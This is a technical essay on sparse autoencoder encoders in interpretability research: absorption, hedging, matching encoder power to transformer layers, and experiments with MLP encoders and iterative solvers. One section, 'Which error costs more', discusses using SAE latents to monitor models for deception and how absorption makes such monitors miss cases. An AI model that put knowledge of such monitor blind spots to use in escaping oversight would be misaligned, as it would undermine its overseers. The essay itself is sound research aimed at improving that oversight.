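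They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others and some with TopK encoders. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases in which the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives another example, in which a latent for female names comes to represent every female name except Lily because another latent represents Lily specifically.

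Dorrell's analysis suggests that a stronger encoder would not prevent this. He proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is, whatever the angle between their columns. Such a dictionary therefore can't have both a latent for all dogs and a latent for all labradors. It must either split "dog" into breeds or have a "dog" latent that covers only the remaining dogs. The proof assumes an ideal encoder, so the error comes from the objective rather than from weak inference.

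Dorrell also checked a standard SAE on GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no pairs that violated the condition on text like the SAE's training data, but he did find violations on computer code and on French and German text. Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an SAE to be optimal. Still, a one-layer encoder already behaves as an ideal one would in this respect. Absorption, a common criticism of simple SAEs, gives little reason to replace their encoders unless the objective changes too.

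### Missed features, hedging and residual error

Some errors come from the encoder. With three feature directions 120 degrees apart, a one-layer encoder gives a weak feature a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. A trained encoder also adapts to the combinations of features in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that its accuracy falls when familiar features appear in new combinations, whereas a solver that works on each activation from scratch does not depend on past combinations.

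Encoders get feature strengths wrong because of interference, which a better encoder can remove, and because of the L1 penalty. If one latent with value $z$ has to represent a feature of strength $f$, the loss $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = f - \lambda/2$, so every value comes out too small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the penalty rewards smaller values even when they don't change which latents fire. FISTA minimises the same loss, so its values are also too small.

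A feature can also be missing from the dictionary. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "December" but none for "Christmas", which appears at strength 1 in 30 percent of the texts about December. With a column purely for December, the average squared error on those texts is 0.3. If the column also includes an amount $\beta$ of the Christmas direction, the error is

$$0.3\,(1 - \beta)^2 + 0.7\,\beta^2,$$

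which is lowest at $\beta = 0.3$, where it falls to 0.21. The latent now adds a little Christmas to every December text. David Chanin and two colleagues named this feature hedging in 2025 and found that it affects SAEs with too few latents for the features they have to describe. In this example the encoder can detect December perfectly and the column still comes out wrong. No encoder can report Christmas separately when there is only one column for both.

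Too few *active* latents per token can have a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that the SAE then mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and that activating too many latents also leads to solutions that mix them. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs activate too few. Widening the dictionary should reduce hedging, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, so perhaps no width avoids both errors.

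The residual, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, contains whatever the dictionary fails to describe. Some of it may be ordinary features. Dorrell shows that a locally optimal dictionary can leave out a feature if the feature varies widely while each latent is off. Gao and colleagues observed that the error falls with width as a power law plus a constant, a result discussed in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. If the trend continued, some error would remain at any width. It can't continue forever on the training data, because a TopK SAE with one latent for each training activation has no error. But at practical widths, the activations apparently contain something that more latents do not capture.

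Low residual error does not show that the latents are right, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features in synthetic data. A stronger encoder can address only the part of such a failure that comes from inference.

### The form of the encoder as an assumption

An encoder's form also determines which concepts a latent can stand for. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can't match a concept that fills a wedge. A TopK latent can do better, because it has to outrank other latents, and each comparison adds another flat piece to its boundary. *Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur and colleagues, makes the more general point that each type of SAE assumes something about how concepts are arranged, and switching types can reveal some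 concepts and hide others.

The matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues is based on a different assumption, that an encoder can remove concepts from an activation one at a time. This suits hierarchies, because once the encoder has subtracted "animal", it can detect "dog" in what remains without interference from the broader concept. But an early mistake can be permanent. In the "happy cat" example with $p = 3$ and $q = 2$, the encoder first assigns 3.54 to $c$, which adds too much of "happy", and later steps can't remove the excess if latent values must stay non-negative. The encoder is more powerful than a single layer, but it is still biased towards features that fit its procedure.

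*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) questions an assumption that all these encoders share, which is that each activation can be encoded separately. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has one activation for each. A standard SAE encodes every patch separately, so shuffling the patches doesn't change its loss. But neighbouring patches usually show the same object, and the paper finds that a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than random patches from the same image do. A standard SAE often splits one object among several latents or leaves holes in its coverage of the object.

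Their alternative has two encoders. The first uses only a patch's neighbours to predict the concepts they share. The second encodes what is left of the patch's own activation. A spatial term in the loss pushes the first encoder's outputs for neighbouring patches to be similar. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, they compared the best latent for each labelled kind of object with a linear probe. With TopK, the two-encoder design raised the latents' score from 57.5 to 65.4 percent of the probe's, but made reconstruction less accurate. In synthetic tests, the same design recovered concepts less well without the spatial term, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

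It is less clear what we can learn from these results about the features the model uses. The first encoder gets no input from the patch it describes, so it can activate a "grass" latent on a patch whose activation contains no trace of grass. This counts as an improvement if a person has labelled the patch as grass. But if the model doesn't represent grass at that patch either, activating the latent makes the SAE describe the model less accurately, even though it describes the image better.

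### Which error costs more

How much encoder power to accept depends partly on what the SAE is for. If someone uses a latent to monitor a model for deception, they can review a false alarm but won't know to look at a missed case. Chanin and colleagues say that absorption makes latents unreliable for detecting bias and deceptive behaviour. For monitoring, it is therefore worth accepting some false latents to miss fewer cases, unless the behaviour is so rare that false alarms far outnumber real cases.

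A stronger encoder helps a monitor only if it makes latents miss fewer inputs that contain their features. In the "happy cat" example it causes a new miss, because the "cat" latent does not fire on happy cats. The monitor could fix this by adding up what all the latents contribute along the "cat" direction. But that amounts to reading the direction with a linear probe, and in the first-letter task no SAE latent performed as well as the probe. SAEs are more useful for monitoring when nobody has the labels needed to train a probe.

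False latents do more harm in reverse engineering. A researcher tracing how a model computes its answer would treat "happy cat" as one of the model's variables. Changing it would even alter the output, because its column moves both real features. The researcher would then look for a component that detects happy cats, although the model has none. An ordinary missed feature leaves a residual that the researcher can measure and report as unexplained, but the false latent leaves none because the reconstruction is exact. Absorption is awkward for both purposes because it hides a feature without leaving a residual.

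Researchers can also choose between these errors by changing how many latents are active. In the first-letter task, SAEs with few active latents tended to have letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With many active latents, the letter latents tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often. A researcher could use a sparser SAE for reverse engineering and a denser one for monitoring without changing the encoder, though *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that making an SAE too sparse or too dense would cause its latents to mix features.

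## The argument for matching the encoder to the transformer

O'Neill and colleagues reply to the 2023 concern that stronger methods could find features the transformer doesn't use. They call the restriction to one-layer encoders "overly restrictive", because a transformer's activations come from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They expect an encoder to extract better features when its complexity matches that of the activations. As evidence, they report that on GPT-2 Small, the latents of their MLP encoder got higher interpretability scores than those of a standard SAE.

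### An earlier exchange

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post by Bussmann and Leask (2024). One commenter argued that an SAE is meant to solve the sparse coding problem, and that a single-layer encoder is too weak to do so. The commenter suspected that the resulting error in the codes was large enough to matter, and suggested limiting the overlap between dictionary columns or adding layers to the encoder.

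The answer probably came from Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Its writer mentioned "a post from my team" on inference-time optimisation, which means keeping the trained dictionary and solving for the codes, and Nanda's team had published work on this. Bussmann and Leask also did their project in his research stream. The writer was unsure what to do about the error, because a latent's value should be something the model could extract. A language model can't easily extract what a deep encoder finds, so the writer called the encoder's simplicity "in some ways a feature, not a bug".

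The commenter agreed that features should not be too hard to extract, but thought a single-layer encoder was too conservative, since a language model doesn't have to extract everything from an activation in one step. They wondered how close a two-layer encoder would get to inference-time optimisation.

Both sides therefore accept that a latent should be something the model could extract, but they disagree about how many steps the model may take to extract it.

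### The argument in premises

Together, the paper and the forum comment give the following argument:

1. An activation is the result of many layers of computation, so some of its features may take more than one step to read.
2. The transformer has several layers left after the activation, so it can take more than one step.
3. An encoder no more powerful than those remaining layers can only find features that the transformer could compute too.
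4. Encoders with a hidden layer find better features than one-layer encoders.

If all this is true, researchers should use encoders with hidden layers, as long as the encoders are no more powerful than the transformer's remaining layers. The premise about the remaining layers comes from the forum comment; O'Neill and colleagues do not include it.

Bricken and colleagues defended simple encoders by comparing an SAE to an MLP layer, but the comparison supports this argument. A latent of a one-layer encoder corresponds to a single neuron in an MLP layer. Neurons in the next MLP layer take weighted sums of such neurons' outputs, so they compute functions with one hidden layer. An encoder with one hidden layer computes the same kind of function, so its latents correspond to neurons only two MLP layers into the transformer's later computation.

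The amortisation gap theorem supports the same conclusion. It proves a limit on what the next layer's neurons can read, but not on what the rest of the model can compute through several nonlinear layers.

The premise about better features is weaker than it looks, because "better" means that a language model could explain the latents more accurately. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger encoders learn latents nobody can understand. But a latent can be easy to explain because it follows a pattern in the text, whether or not the transformer uses it. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say the MLP encoder's advantage requires investigation.

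### Writing a feature and reading it

O'Neill and colleagues compare the encoder with the layers that produced the activation. We can call those layers the writer and the layers after the activation the reader. Writing a feature can take much more computation than reading it. A model might need ten layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, and then record the result along a single direction, which a later layer can read with one dot product.

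Reading features can also take more computation than writing them. In the example with three features in a plane, writing the features only requires adding up their directions, but reading their strengths requires a hidden layer.

The computation that produces an activation gets more complex through the network, while the computation that uses it gets simpler. In a transformer with twelve blocks (each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer), the activation after block 2 has two blocks before it and ten after it, while the activation after block 11 has only one block after it. An encoder matched to the computation before the activation would therefore be most powerful at the end of the network, where the model can do the least with the features the encoder finds. After the last block, only a rescaling step and a linear map to the logits remain, so no later part of the model corresponds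 to a hidden layer in the encoder.

Training changes the early layers according to their effect on the output, so if a feature took many layers to compute, some later part of the transformer probably reads it. But the complexity of computing a feature doesn't show that reading it takes many steps, and training may well favour a format that is easy to read.

It is better to match the encoder to the part of the transformer that reads the activations, as the forum comment does. The right encoder then depends on the layer. Several hidden layers may be justified near the start of the network, and none at the very end. Stronger inference could still be useful at the end, as in the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, but because the last step is linear, not because of matching.

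### Equal power does not mean the same function

Even if the encoder and the transformer's later layers were equally powerful, they would learn different things because their training objectives differ. The reconstruction loss weights errors equally in every direction, but the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, which might explain why they disturb the model. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* tested this by shortening the original activations to the same length while keeping their direction. The model's predictions hardly changed, so the disturbance must come from the direction of the reconstruction.

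A small experiment in the blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) suggests the effect can be large. An SAE with eight active latents explained 96 percent of the variance in the activations of a middle layer of a model with 410 million parameters. Replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 76 percent (confidence interval 62 to 95 percent).

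SAEs with equally powerful encoders still learn partly different latents. EleutherAI, a research group, compared SAEs trained with different random seeds and counted latents as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Many latents appeared in only one SAE, and a significant number of these fired more often than the latents that all the SAEs shared.

Dictionary size also matters. Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 Small and found that 657 latents in the larger one, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Both SAEs used the same transformer, layer and type of encoder, so these alone do not determine which features an SAE finds.

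However, the matching argument only requires that the remaining layers *could* compute any function the encoder can learn, not that they do compute it. In terms of usable information, the encoder's class $\mathcal{V}$ has to lie inside the model's class. Every latent is then computable downstream, whatever loss the encoder minimises. Researchers who also want the encoder to learn what the model does can change the training objective, for example by using transcoders, which learn to imitate a component's output.

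### Thousands of latents at once

An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, far too few to compute all 16,896 latents of the MLP encoder separately. But the model doesn't have to extract all the features at once. It can read one feature in one layer and another in the next, or ignore most of them on a given text. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the remaining layers could compute any *single* latent. Leaving out the biases, the value of latent $i$ in an MLP encoder is

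$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j v_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)\Big),$$

where $w_j$ is the reading direction of hidden unit $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is the weight with which it contributes to the latent.

A transformer could compute this as follows. One neuron takes the place of each hidden unit. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$, multiplies the result by $v_{ij}$ and adds it to the running vector along a spare direction. The neurons can be in different layers, because the original activation remains part of the running vector. Once all of them have contributed, the spare direction holds the whole sum, and a neuron in a later layer applies the outer ReLU. (This ignores the rescaling between layers and assumes that the other additions don't get in the way. GPT-2 also uses a smoothed version of ReLU.)

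A single latent takes up only one direction of the running vector, however many hidden units the encoder has. But the running vector can hold at most 768 latents without interference. A matched encoder can therefore show that the model could compute any one of its latents, but not that the model could compute all of them together.

### Depth, width and operations

To say that an encoder is no more powerful than the remaining layers, we need a measure of power, and researchers have not agreed on one. The choice matters a great deal for the case that O'Neill and colleagues studied. They trained their encoder on the activations at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve blocks. If the layer numbers start from zero, as they do in much interpretability software, and the activation is the input to that layer, three blocks remain. If the numbers start from one, four remain. The table assumes three:

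| | One-layer encoder | MLP encoder | One MLP layer of GPT-2 Small | Last three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear steps in sequence | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Width of each hidden layer | no hidden layer | 8,448 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Weights | 13 million | 149 million | 5 million | 21 million |

Each weight is used in one multiplication per token, so the last row is also a rough count of operations. The MLP encoder is well within the power of the remaining blocks in depth, but it is almost three times too wide and uses seven times too many operations. It has more weights than all of GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million. Even the one-layer encoder has nearly three times as many weights as an MLP layer.

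Most of these weights exist because the encoder computes so many latents. A single latent depends on about 6.5 million of them, fewer than the remaining blocks have. The comparison is closer if we count neurons. In the construction above, the last block has to apply the latent's outer ReLU, so the hidden units must fit into the remaining blocks before it. With three blocks left, those earlier blocks have 6,144 neurons, too few for 8,448 hidden units. With four left, they have 9,216, which is enough only if those neurons do nothing else.

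So it is not clear that this encoder satisfies the matching argument, even for one latent at a time. But many latents may depend on only a small part of the hidden layer. A researcher could check this by removing hidden units and measuring how much a latent's values change. If 200 hidden units account for nearly all of a latent's behaviour, a single MLP layer has more than enough neurons to reproduce that behaviour.

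Depth alone would be a poor measure of an encoder's power, because extra width can make up for missing depth. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of activations if the layer is wide enough. A rule that allowed one hidden layer of any width would therefore let the encoder approximate almost any function.

Iterative encoders match the transformer's depth much less closely. O'Neill and colleagues also trained one that took 100 steps for each batch of activations, while three transformer blocks provide six nonlinear steps. Even a LISTA encoder's ten to twenty layers are too many at this point in the network. The matching argument therefore supports a moderately sized MLP encoder much more strongly than a solver like FISTA.

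The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* is about a different kind of match, between the encoder's form and how concepts are arranged in the activations. An encoder could match in this sense and still be more powerful than the transformer layers that read those concepts.

The best answer to the problem of measurement is probably to make the encoder less powerful, on every measure, than the transformer layers that follow it. For an SAE on GPT-2 Small, Pimentel and colleagues' architectural bottleneck principle would suggest an encoder with a hidden layer of at most 3,072 units, used only at layers with at least two blocks left. The remaining layers could then compute any single latent. O'Neill and colleagues could have tested an encoder this narrow. If it kept most of the wider encoder's advantage, their argument would be considerably stronger.

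### Reading across tokens

An SAE encoder usually reads the activation of one token, while the attention layers that follow can combine activations from many tokens. A commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that a language model attends to its internal states at earlier positions, which carry far more information than the tokens themselves.

Averaging over tokens can help a model read a weak feature. Suppose a feature has strength 0.25 at each of 25 tokens, and interference shifts each reading up or down by 0.3 on average. At a single token, the interference usually hides the feature. If an attention head averages the 25 readings and the interference is independent from token to token, the typical shift falls to 0.06. The model can then detect the feature easily with linear readings, but a one-layer encoder that reads each token separately can't.

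So an encoder can be weaker than the reader in one respect and stronger in another. This is compatible with the matching argument, which only requires that the encoder not exceed the reader. But adding hidden layers to an encoder can't fully match it to a transformer, because the transformer may detect a feature by comparing tokens rather than by doing more computation on one token. An encoder that reads several tokens would be a closer match, but it could activate a latent on a token whose own activation contains no trace of the feature, as in the two-encoder design of Mencattini and colleagues.

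Attention lets the model use more activations, but doesn't give it more steps. Information from an activation at layer 9 passes through at most three or four blocks before the model predicts a token, whichever positions it passes through. The amount of computation that can use an activation also depends on its position in the text. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. An activation near the start of a text may therefore be used at many later positions, while the last token's activation can't be used at any later position until the model continues the text.

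### What the model could compute and what it does compute

Matching the encoder to the transformer can establish that the later layers could compute a latent. If an encoder is no more powerful than the remaining layers, its hidden layer is no reason to reject its latents. Nanda's probable objection in the forum, that a language model can't easily extract what a deep encoder finds, then applies only to encoders deeper or wider than the rest of the model. This is useful for the early and middle layers of a large transformer, which may have dozens of blocks after them.

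But the result is weaker evidence of what the transformer does when the reader is more powerful, because a powerful reader could compute many things that it never does. The extreme case is an encoder as powerful as a whole language model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* discusses a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. It quotes the developers' warning that the describing model could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". The model under study might be capable of the same inference without performing it.

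Even very strict matching does not solve this problem. The next MLP layer would need only one extra neuron to make the value of the false "happy cat" latent linearly readable. An encoder with a single hidden unit for this purpose is weaker than any transformer block, so the latent passes the test even though the model in that example has no component that detects happy cats.

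## Experiments with stronger encoders

A stronger encoder that the matching argument permits may still be no better at finding features. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their measures of "better" are easy to confuse:

| Measure | What it compares | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation coefficient (MCC) | latent values with the strengths of known features | recovery |
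| Column similarity | dictionary columns with known feature directions | recovery (dictionary only) |
| Support precision | the latents an encoder activates with the features that are present | recovery (mainly the encoder) |
| Reconstruction error | an activation with its reconstruction | how well the code describes the activation |
| Loss recovered | the model's loss on its original activations with its loss on the reconstructions | use, but only of the reconstruction as a whole |
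| Explanation score (F1) | where a latent fires with where a written explanation predicts it will | interpretability |
| Probe accuracy | labels with a classifier's predictions from the latents | what information the latents hold |

Recovery means finding the features that are really in the activations. Researchers can measure it only on synthetic data, where they chose the features themselves. On a language model they have to rely on the last four measures, none of which shows that the model uses a particular latent. Loss recovered does depend on the model's later layers, but the SAE with the false "happy cat" latent would still get a perfect score on it, because the SAE's reconstruction is exact.

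### Synthetic data with known features

O'Neill and colleagues built 8-dimensional activations from 16 features, with 3 active in each example. They also ran one larger experiment with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. Ignoring constants, the small problem needs about 5 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 14 for linear reading, and the large one needs about 78 and 520. Both experiments used a number of dimensions between these two limits, where a stronger encoder should have an advantage.

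Their main measure was the MCC. It pairs each feature with a different latent so that the pairs correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. An MCC of 1 means that every latent rises and falls exactly with its feature.

In one setting, the encoders were trained to predict the true codes from the activations, with no dictionary to learn. An MLP encoder with 1,024 hidden units ended about 0.1 above the one-layer encoder. Both had the same labels, so the difference comes from what the two encoders can compute or learn. In the larger experiment, which covered only this setting, the gap was slightly wider, and MLPs of every width overtook the one-layer encoder after roughly the same total computation. This is good evidence that the amortisation gap exists in trained encoders as well as in theory. But nobody has the true codes for a language model, so these results don't show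 what an SAE with an MLP encoder would learn from activations alone.

In another setting, they fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations with it. The MLPs' MCC was nearly 10 percent higher than the one-layer encoder's, and an MLP with 32 hidden units eventually did as well as one with 256. An iterative solver that started from the one-layer encoder's output did best. But the solver's objective has a sparsity penalty to single out the right code, and the paper's stated objective for the two encoders does not. So part of the solver's lead may come from the penalty rather than from its extra steps.

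In the remaining setting, both the codes and the dictionary are unknown, as they are when SAEs are used in practice. The MLP's dictionary was about 10 percent better than the standard SAE's, but its codes were only slightly better. Replacing the standard SAE's encoder with a solver after training didn't help much either. Sparse coding, which uses a solver throughout training, gave codes more than 10 percent better than any other method's. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of features, dimensions and active features, the MLP and the standard SAE performed about equally well. Sparse coding beat the standard SAE almost everywhere, most clearly where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

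The MLP had a clear advantage when the researchers supplied half of the answer, but most of it disappeared without that help. Sparse coding kept its advantage, though it may be smaller on realistic data. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, every method did worse and sparse coding's lead shrank. O'Neill and colleagues also tried a standard software package for classical dictionary learning, which generally outperformed their own simple versions of all the methods. It is therefore hard to say how the methods would compare if they were well tuned.

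### A good solver with a bad dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two tasks more thoroughly, using 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active. They also tested the methods on new combinations of features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test.

Given the true dictionary, FISTA nearly solved the problem at every size. Its MCC on familiar combinations was at least 0.95. A simple classifier trained on its codes correctly classified whether feature 1 was above half strength in about 97 percent of the new combinations. The activations therefore contained enough information, and an iterative method could extract it.

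With a dictionary from a trained SAE, FISTA lost almost all of this advantage. The SAE's own encoder, FISTA starting from zeros, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output all had an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Classical dictionary learning with FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. The columns of the SAEs' dictionaries had the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck, and that better inference can't make up for a bad one.

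The conclusion is convincing for the SAEs tested, but some of these SAEs were poor. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90 percent of their latents on a typical example, when only 10 features were present. Few researchers would use an SAE like that. The SAEs' MCC also stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 regardless of the number of activation dimensions. Adding dimensions should ease the limits on what one layer can read, so this plateau probably reflects how the SAEs were trained.

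The penalty also matters more than the main result suggests. The first test ran FISTA with a penalty 1,000 times larger than the one used to train the SAEs, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated it with many values. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA on a frozen SAE dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. This is a real improvement, though still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reaches with the true dictionary.

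TopK SAEs are a more important exception. With 100 features, their dictionary columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA on such a dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only about half of the latents that the TopK encoder activated were correct. In a separate experiment of the same size, TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45. The dictionary was nearly right and the encoder seems to have been the weaker part, so encoders do matter once the dictionary is good.

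On the largest problems, no method learned a good dictionary. With 5,000 features, classical dictionary learning produced columns whose similarity to the true directions was only about 0.25, and with 10,000 its MCC fell to about 0.3. But these experiments used 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 features, an average feature is active in only five of them, and I would not expect any method to learn thousands of directions from so little data. On the problem with 100 features, the classical method's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. More data might also help on the large problems, although it barely improved the SAEs on the small one.

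Barin-Pacela and colleagues also combined the two approaches by using a TopK dictionary as the starting point for classical dictionary learning. With 100 features, this reached an MCC of 0.94 within 5 rounds of updates, while starting from a random dictionary took about 50. With 5,000 features or more, the advantage disappeared.

### New combinations of features

MLP encoders and iterative solvers are both stronger than a one-layer encoder, but they fail in different ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed this with three features in two dimensions, much like the earlier example. Their training data contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together.

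In one experiment, an SAE's encoder had an extra hidden layer of 256 units. It recovered the features almost perfectly on the pairs it had seen in training. On the new pair, features 1 and 3, it was completely wrong, because it described every activation with a combination it had seen in training. The encoder was powerful enough to get all three pairs right, since three hidden units can do so. But no training example came from the region between the directions of features 1 and 3, so training didn't constrain the encoder's output there. FISTA with the right dictionary handles the new pair as easily as the others.

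Here the encoder marks the wrong features as active, even though the features are real and the dictionary may contain all of them. This differs from the failure that worried Bricken and colleagues. Extra hidden layers could make the encoder's errors worse by fitting the feature combinations in the training data more closely.

We don't know how often it happens in language models. If an SAE is trained on billions of activations, its training data will include most pairs of common features but may lack many pairs of rare ones. If two features are each active on one token in 100,000 and occur independently, they coincide about once in 10 billion tokens, and Bricken and colleagues used only 8 billion activations. Someone who wants to detect rare and dangerous behaviour may care most about such combinations.

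### Interpretability scores on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also compared a standard SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. LCA is an iterative sparse coding method in which active latents suppress others with overlapping dictionary columns. Each method learned 16,896 latents from 406 million tokens of web text.

| | Standard SAE | MLP encoder | Iterative (LCA) |
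|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active latents per token | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median explanation score (F1) | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

They scored 500 randomly chosen latents from each method. For each latent, they gave the language model GPT-4o the ten tokens on which the latent was most active and the output words it promotes and suppresses most, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the latent. The latent's score was the F1 score of these predictions, which combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples that were found. A perfect score is 1.

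The MLP encoder's large lead, about 0.23, is the best evidence that a hidden layer doesn't make latents harder to understand. The MLP also reconstructed the activations more accurately with fewer active latents.

Dead latents complicate the comparison because they never fire and can't be scored, and the MLP encoder had twice as many. If they would have been the hardest to explain, leaving them out makes the scores too high. I checked one simple possibility, that the MLP's live latents fire more often and so are easier to explain. Dividing the number of active latents per token by the number of live latents gives an average firing rate of 0.24 percent for both encoders. So the average firing rate doesn't account for the difference, though the typical latent's rate might.

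The reported statistics contain an error or leave something out. O'Neill and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether some groups of scores rank higher than others, and they report a test statistic of 1,856. For 1,500 scores, the statistic can't exceed 1,499, even if the groups don't overlap at all. The test may have used several scores for each latent, which would overstate the amount of independent evidence. The difference in medians would probably be significant in any correct test, but it comes from only one trained model per method, at one layer.

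The result for the iterative method neither supports nor undermines the claim that such methods find uninterpretable features. Its codes contained no exact zeros, so O'Neill and colleagues had to count every value below 0.00001 as inactive to get a figure of 18.6. It also reconstructed the activations less accurately than the standard SAE. They attribute its low interpretability score to poor training and say that their implementation was not optimised for an experiment of this size.

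A latent can also get a high explanation score because it responds to something simple. Two of the paper's three example MLP latents respond to a single word, "than" in comparisons and "to" before a verb of purpose. Three examples are too few to generalise from, but single-token latents were also the main reason for the high scores that Bricken and colleagues got from a randomised transformer. The score is evidence about whether a latent is interpretable, not about whether GPT-2 uses it.

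The score also mostly reflects strong activations, because the explanations come from the ten strongest examples. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters for comparing encoders because two inference methods are most likely to disagree on weak activations.

### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) shows that disagreement. The team tested inference-time optimisation on trained SAEs, using gradient pursuit as the solver mainly because it runs efficiently on the chips used to train neural networks.

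They kept the SAE's dictionary partly because they considered the concern of Bricken and colleagues important. A solver that only recomputes the codes can't add latents that the SAE didn't already have. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In the pentagon, the dictionary was exactly right, and matching pursuit still returned a feature that the network had not written.

To measure the effect, the team put the reconstruction into the language model in place of the original activation and calculated the loss recovered:

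$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

Here $L$ is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A value of 1 means the reconstruction is as good as the original. On the neuron outputs of a one-layer model, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more loss than the encoder with the same number of active latents. Gradient pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it can't produce this result without a good dictionary.

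Some of the improvement may be an artefact of counting active latents. The team noted that SAEs often have many small activations, which add to the count but contribute little to the reconstruction, whereas gradient pursuit tends to activate a latent strongly or not at all. If an SAE activates 40 latents and 15 of them hardly matter, its encoder looks worse than a solver that does equally well with 25, but deleting the 15 would close the gap. Part of gradient pursuit's advantage may also come from having no L1 penalty to shrink its values, and some one-layer encoders avoid this shrinkage too.

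For one interpretable latent, the team found that the encoder and gradient pursuit gave closely matching values where the latent was strongly active, but barely correlated values where it was weakly active. They did not know whether the weak activations were mostly noise or whether the two methods detect weak but real features differently. They inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but advised against routinely replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit without a more detailed study.

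The case for stronger encoders is hardest to settle for weak features. In the low-dimensional examples, an iterative method could find a weak feature that the one-layer encoder missed, but it could also detect one that wasn't there. Loss recovered doesn't distinguish these cases, because weak activations have little effect on the loss whether or not the feature is present.

The team also compared dictionaries from SAEs with different numbers of active latents. The best came from an SAE that activated 99 on average, and it beat the others even when gradient pursuit could use far fewer latents. Keeping only the encoder's largest values, instead of using gradient pursuit, gave a similar result. When both were limited to 20 active latents, a dictionary trained with about 100 recovered more loss than one trained with 20. So training an SAE at a different sparsity and then keeping only its largest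 activations can improve it without a solver or a stronger encoder.

### Solvers on more recent models

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compares a TopK encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that refits the strengths of all the chosen latents each time it picks another. Both activated exactly 64 latents, so small activations couldn't distort the count.

The purpose of the paper was to save memory. Each dictionary column in an expander SAE has only a few nonzero entries, at positions drawn at random before training. The encoder reuses the dictionary's columns as its reading directions. In the smallest version, each column has 7 nonzero entries out of 2,048. These are the results on one layer each of two language models:

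| Loss recovered | Encoder | Orthogonal matching pursuit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 7 entries per column | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 102 entries per column | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 7 entries per column | 0.608 | 0.726 | 0.118 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 102 entries per column | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.040 |

The solver removed about 42 percent of the shortfall in the smallest version on Qwen and about 30 percent on Llama. These are the largest gains in the paper, but they are measured against an encoder that can't set its reading directions independently of its dictionary columns. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing this restriction rather than from overcoming the limits of one-layer encoders in general.

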